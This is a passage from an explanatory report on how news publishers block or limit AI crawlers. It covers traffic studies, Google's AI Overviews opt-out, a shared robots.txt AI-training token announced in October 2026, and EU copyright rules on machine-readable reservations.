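Zhao and Berman (2025), of Rutgers and Wharton, found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that blocking AI bots reduced publishers' weekly traffic by about 7%. Of the 30 large newspaper sites they studied, 24 eventually disallowed AI bots in robots.txt, most of them starting in the second half of 2023.

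Newspapers were losing readers anyway, so a simple comparison of traffic before and after would exaggerate the effect. Zhao and Berman compared each publisher that blocked with publishers that hadn't done so yet or never did. With invented numbers, in millions of weekly visits:

```
                            before    after    change
publishers that blocked      10.0      9.0      −10%
other publishers             10.0      9.7       −3%

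estimated effect of blocking:   −10% − (−3%) = −7 percentage points
```

The comparison is valid only if the two groups' traffic would have followed the same trend without the blocks. Their traffic did move together before the blocks. When the researchers assigned publishers random blocking dates, the drop disappeared, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The estimate is still imprecise, so it is uncertain how many human readers the publishers lost. In the main traffic data, the plausible loss ranges from less than 1% to 13%. A panel that records the browsing of American households shows a loss of about 6%, with a range from a 14% loss to a 2% gain. A second statistical method puts the loss in the same panel at 2%. An earlier version of the study estimated that large publishers lost 23% of their monthly visits, according to PPC Land.

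Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is hard to accept because the blocks had very little time to change what ChatGPT told its users. Blocking couldn't change models that OpenAI had already trained, and ChatGPT's browsing was off until late September 2023.

The effect also faded, and after about 20 weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. They found no loss among sites ranked 101st to 500th, though traffic estimates for smaller sites are less accurate.

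All these results predate May 2024, when few people used chatbots to find news. Refusing a search bot could hurt a publisher more today because it can keep the publisher out of current answers. But the newer allowlists usually admit the bots that send readers. Reuters still lets in bots from Google, Bing and OpenAI, and told Digiday about a month after the change that its traffic hadn't fallen. It also saved enough on serving bots to cover nearly all of what it pays its bot-blocking supplier.

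### Leaving Google's AI answers

A publisher that uses an allowlist can't easily leave Google off it, because Google accounted for 91% of the referrals Cloudflare counted in October 2026. Googlebot also collects the pages for AI Overviews. *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023) announced Google-Extended, but that control doesn't cover AI Overviews. Until 2026, a site could keep a page out of Google's AI search features only by keeping it out of Search, according to Search Engine Journal.

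On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers "effective controls" over the use of their search content in generative AI. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to attribute content clearly and to give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with that content in AI features. Google has nine months to comply. The European Commission has been investigating the same search features since 2025, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026).

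Google's new control is a setting in Search Console, its free tool for website owners. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, owners can use it to exclude a whole site from AI Overviews, the more conversational AI Mode, and AI features in Google's Discover feed. Google includes every site unless its owner changes the setting. Google told the CMA it needed the full nine months to build a control for individual pages.

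Excluding a site shouldn't affect its ordinary search ranking, and it has no effect on AI training, which has its own control. By 31 August, Google had made the setting available worldwide, along with reports on how often a site appears in AI answers. The reports omit clicks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*, so a publisher might see that an AI Overview showed its link 50,000 times in a month but not how many readers that brought. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that publishers doubt they can judge the risk of opting out if they don't have click data.

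The AI Overview can also still appear after a publisher opts out. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same court ruling and one opts out. Google can summarise the other nine, and the one that opted out keeps its ordinary link below the summary but loses its link in the summary. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* makes this argument against the CMA's remedy. Google would face more pressure if all ten newspapers opted out, but each would then be tempted to return and get the only link in the summary. Some publishers can't opt out because of new deals with Google, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* (Tobitt, 2026).

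### Archives and small publishers

Some publishers also keep out the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that preserves old web pages, because they fear that AI companies will scrape its copies. More than 340 American local news sites now limit its access, Techdirt reports, citing a Nieman Lab analysis. If one of these sites closes or quietly changes a story, the public may have no other copy. Researchers also lose records like those Zhao and Berman used to count the pages that publishers put online.

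An allowlist makes it easier to cause this kind of harm by accident, because it excludes every archive, academic crawler and new search engine that the publisher didn't think to name. The publisher can add them, but only if it knows they exist. Reuters watched its bot traffic for two years before deciding which bots it could refuse without losing revenue, and a small newsroom is unlikely to have time to do the same.

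Small publishers also have less to bargain with. An AI company can usually answer its users' questions without access to one local newspaper, but Dow Jones publishes financial news that many people pay for, and it can afford to sue. Search Engine Journal warns that refusing bots by default could remain a tool for big publishers if only the biggest ones get deals.

A small site can still have good reasons to refuse bots, such as lower server costs. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how Bay City News, a local outlet in California, turned to stronger blocking after it found that AI bots ignored its robots.txt file. Small publishers would probably have to negotiate together for a better chance of payment. The SPUR Coalition, a group of news organisations developing shared licensing standards, grew from 6 members to 36 in June 2026.

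## The shared robots.txt opt-out from AI training announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour a shared robots.txt rule that lets a site refuse AI training by all four companies at once. The rule covers training only, so a chatbot may still fetch a page to answer a question even if the site has refused training. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) the same day. In the European Union, a refusal like this can have legal force.

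### Naming a use instead of a bot

Until now, an owner who wanted to refuse training had to find out what each company called its training crawler and disallow the crawlers one by one, as News Wire's *Google, OpenAI and Microsoft back one AI training opt-out* (2026) explains. Under Kelley's proposal, the owner puts the name of a use where the name of a bot would normally go. This file refuses training but leaves the site open to search engines:

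```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first line opens a group of rules about AI training, and the second disallows training on the whole site. The third allows it for the press kit, overriding the second because the longest matching path takes precedence, as it does in rules for crawlers. These three lines are Kelley's example, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. The last two lines let every bot visit every page, so search crawlers can still index the site.

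The new name, which Kelley calls a policy token, states what a company may do with a page after collecting it. This is useful when one crawler collects pages for several purposes, because a server can only send a page or refuse. Fox warns that Cloudflare customers who choose to block AI training also stop Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler from visiting for search. Customers who want to refuse training but stay in search need a different setting, "Disallow AI Training".

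The robots.txt standard covers crawling, not how companies use the content, according to a Google video that Southern (2026) reported on in *Google's Illyes* eight days before the announcement. Kelley's proposal gets around this limit without changing the file format. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise, so a new kind of instruction would have no effect there until Google updated the software. But a group with an unfamiliar name is already valid, and bots that don't know the name skip it.

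Existing rules don't count as a shared training preference. Sasson points out that an asterisk group never applies to the token, so a site that disallows every bot with an asterisk would also need to add the new group. Without it, training crawlers that obey the asterisk rule would still stay away, but the site would not have expressed a preference about copies a company already had or got elsewhere.

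Site owners will also find it harder to check whether companies comply. A server log shows when GPTBot opens a page it was disallowed from, but not whether a company later trains on a page that its crawler was allowed to fetch only for other uses. Planted facts like those Seiden and colleagues used might catch some violations, but a model can be trained on a page without being able to repeat its details.

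### What each company has promised

| Company | What a refusal will cover | When |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Training Gemini, and some retrieval for Gemini's answers | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Training; retrieval has a separate setting | From 1 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | "Foundational generative AI training" | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Training, as the draft defines it | Work has started; no date given |

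Google's version does cover some retrieval. Google plans to treat a refusal as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the file has a separate rule for that name, according to the announcement quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Google-Extended also controls grounding in the Gemini app and, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, notes, in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. A site that uses the token to refuse training will therefore also keep its pages out of answers there, unless it adds a rule like this:

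```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

The second group makes the site eligible for the Gemini app's answers again, but it also lets Google train on the site, because Google-Extended covers both uses. An owner therefore cannot use these two controls to refuse Google's training and stay in the app's answers. A forgotten rule allowing Google-Extended would also override the new refusal. Neither control affects AI Overviews, which have their own setting in Search Console.

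Microsoft's new controls will allow a newspaper to refuse training and still let Copilot cite its articles, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. Another setting will let Microsoft's own AI products use a page in answers but keep it out of the grounding services Microsoft offers to others. That could help with the problem Seiden and colleagues raised, that preferences get lost when text passes from one company to another.

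The new settings replace NoArchive and NoCache, the tags that currently limit Microsoft's use of a page. NoArchive originally asked search engines not to offer the public a stored copy. Google dropped it in 2024, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining noarchive*. Reports disagree about when Microsoft will retire these tags. Abu-Fadel gives 1 February 2027, but in the timeline from Microsoft's announcement that is when the new preferences take effect:

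| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Sites with the old tags can start using a temporary grounding control in Bing Webmaster Tools |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft begins honouring the new preferences as it crawls pages |
| 1 March 2027 | Sites that rely on the old tags must have set new preferences to keep their restrictions |
| 30 September 2027 | The temporary grounding preferences expire |

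The old tags will therefore stop applying to AI uses on 1 March. A publisher that added NoArchive years ago will lose its opt-out if it misses the deadline, even if it still wants to opt out.

In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to keep its existing crawler controls, so a site can still refuse GPTBot by name. It doesn't explain whether "foundational" training includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of material). OpenAI plans to give more details when it implements the signal.

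Meta hasn't committed to the token, so a site that wants to refuse its training crawler, one of the busiest bots on Cloudflare's network, still has to name that crawler in robots.txt. In a post on X reported by Abu-Fadel, Meta spokesman Andy Stone expressed strong support for letting publishers state what they want done with their work.

### Uses that are neither training nor search

Kelley took the definition of training from the IETF's AI Preferences working group, which began work in early 2025. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's draft of 19 August, defines only two uses. One is AI model training, which means using content to "modify the learned parameters" of a model that generates text, images or other content. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Fetching an article and adding it to a chatbot's input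 doesn't change these numbers, so it isn't training.

Search means selecting content and directing users to it. The results must link to the original, and any excerpts must serve to help users judge whether a result is relevant. The definition expressly excludes summaries. This is how the two definitions apply to a newspaper article:

| What a company does with the article | Category in the draft |
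|---|---|
| Trains a chatbot's model on it | AI model training |
| Lists it in search results with a link and a short excerpt | Search |
| Trains a ranking model that only the search engine uses | Search |
| Retrieves it and summarises it in a chatbot's answer | Neither |

A publisher could use the draft's `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse training and allow search, but that would express no preference about chatbot summaries, which many publishers now worry about most. The token also can't stop fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI already exempts from robots.txt when a user asks for a page.

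The working group has tried to define a third category for these uses, under names such as "AI use", "inference" and "grounding". *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes those discussions as contentious and unfinished. The group has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, after a longer and more heated debate than the one over training. But the August text of the search and training definitions carried a warning that it did not reflect consensus.

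Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, regrets that the companies didn't add a token for search. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market, so their support could have given sites a simple way to allow search and refuse training. In the sample file, the owner can only do this indirectly, by admitting search crawlers and refusing to let their operators train on the pages.

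### Objections to the proposal

Alex Springer, technical lead at the SPUR Coalition, objected that the companies backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it, calling this "the antithesis" of the standards process. The draft has no official status. Anyone can submit a draft, and more than 1,000 arrive each year, according to Cooper. The working group already had another draft for putting preferences in robots.txt and may or may not adopt Kelley's. But if the four companies honour the token and site owners use it, the group will find it hard to choose anything else.

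The companies can reply that robots.txt itself was in use for 28 years before it became a formal standard. Waiting would also leave site owners with ever longer lists of bots. The token has an advantage over earlier attempts because these companies operate the crawlers. Fox recalls that organisations formed in Google's earlier days to create more complex rules for search engines, but the rules were never adopted. The companies' case is weaker on scope, because they chose to start with the least disputed use and leave retrieval for later.

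Springer also objects that the proposal treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. The vocabulary draft is formally more neutral, since it gives a site that expresses no preference the value "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do then. In practice Springer is probably right, because nothing in the companies' announcements suggests they will stop training on sites that haven't refused. They will treat owners who have never heard of the token much like those who are happy to allow training.

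Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called the token "window dressing", though he thinks it has some value as one more control among many. Abu-Fadel reports that the companies haven't promised to stop buying pages from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A rule about use could apply to those copies too, if companies checked each page's address in the original site's robots.txt file before training. Unless they promise to do that, an opt-out may cover only what their own crawlers collect.

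Keller and Thomson write that an agreement permitting a use will probably still apply if the site's robots.txt refuses that use. A publisher with a licensing deal could therefore use robots.txt to refuse training to everyone without cancelling the deal.

### When a refusal has legal force in the European Union

US law gives robots.txt little force by itself, but EU copyright law lets rightsholders refuse some kinds of copying. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. This exception covers commercial companies, and AI developers rely on it for training. The exception doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for content published online. A developer then needs permission or another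 legal basis. Research organisations have a separate exception under Article 3, which rightsholders can't override with such a reservation.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show that they comply. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. They also promise to respect other suitable machine-readable signals if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically up to date and widely used by rightsholders. All four companies behind the token signed the code, but Meta declined.

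Google describes the new proposal as consistent with the code, which recognises robots.txt as a primary way to express preferences. However, a crawler can ignore the token and still comply with RFC 9309, because the standard only requires a crawler to look for its own name. Until the IETF adopts the token or many sites use it, a company that never promised to honour the token could argue that the code doesn't require it to do so. The four companies would find it harder to argue that they couldn't understand the token, since they publicly endorsed it.

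European courts have disagreed about what counts as a machine-readable refusal. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled against Dutch news publishers in their case against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files refused certain AI bots by name, and the court did not accept this as a valid reservation against HowardsHome. A refusal that names a use instead of particular bots would avoid that problem in a dispute about AI training, but it might not have helped these publishers, because news monitoring isn't model training.

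A German case concerned a refusal written in ordinary language. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset of images and captions. The picture came from a photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated programs. In September 2024, a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception but suggested that software might be able to read such terms well enough to make them machine-readable. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, finding that the terms had not been machine-readable with 2021 technology.

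Under that reasoning, a court could reach a different result for pages copied today, since current language models can easily read terms of service. A robots.txt token avoids the argument about ordinary language, but it wouldn't have given Kneschke control over his picture, because the agency ran the website. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. A photographer in the same position would have to persuade the agency to add the token or find another way to attach a refusal to the image.
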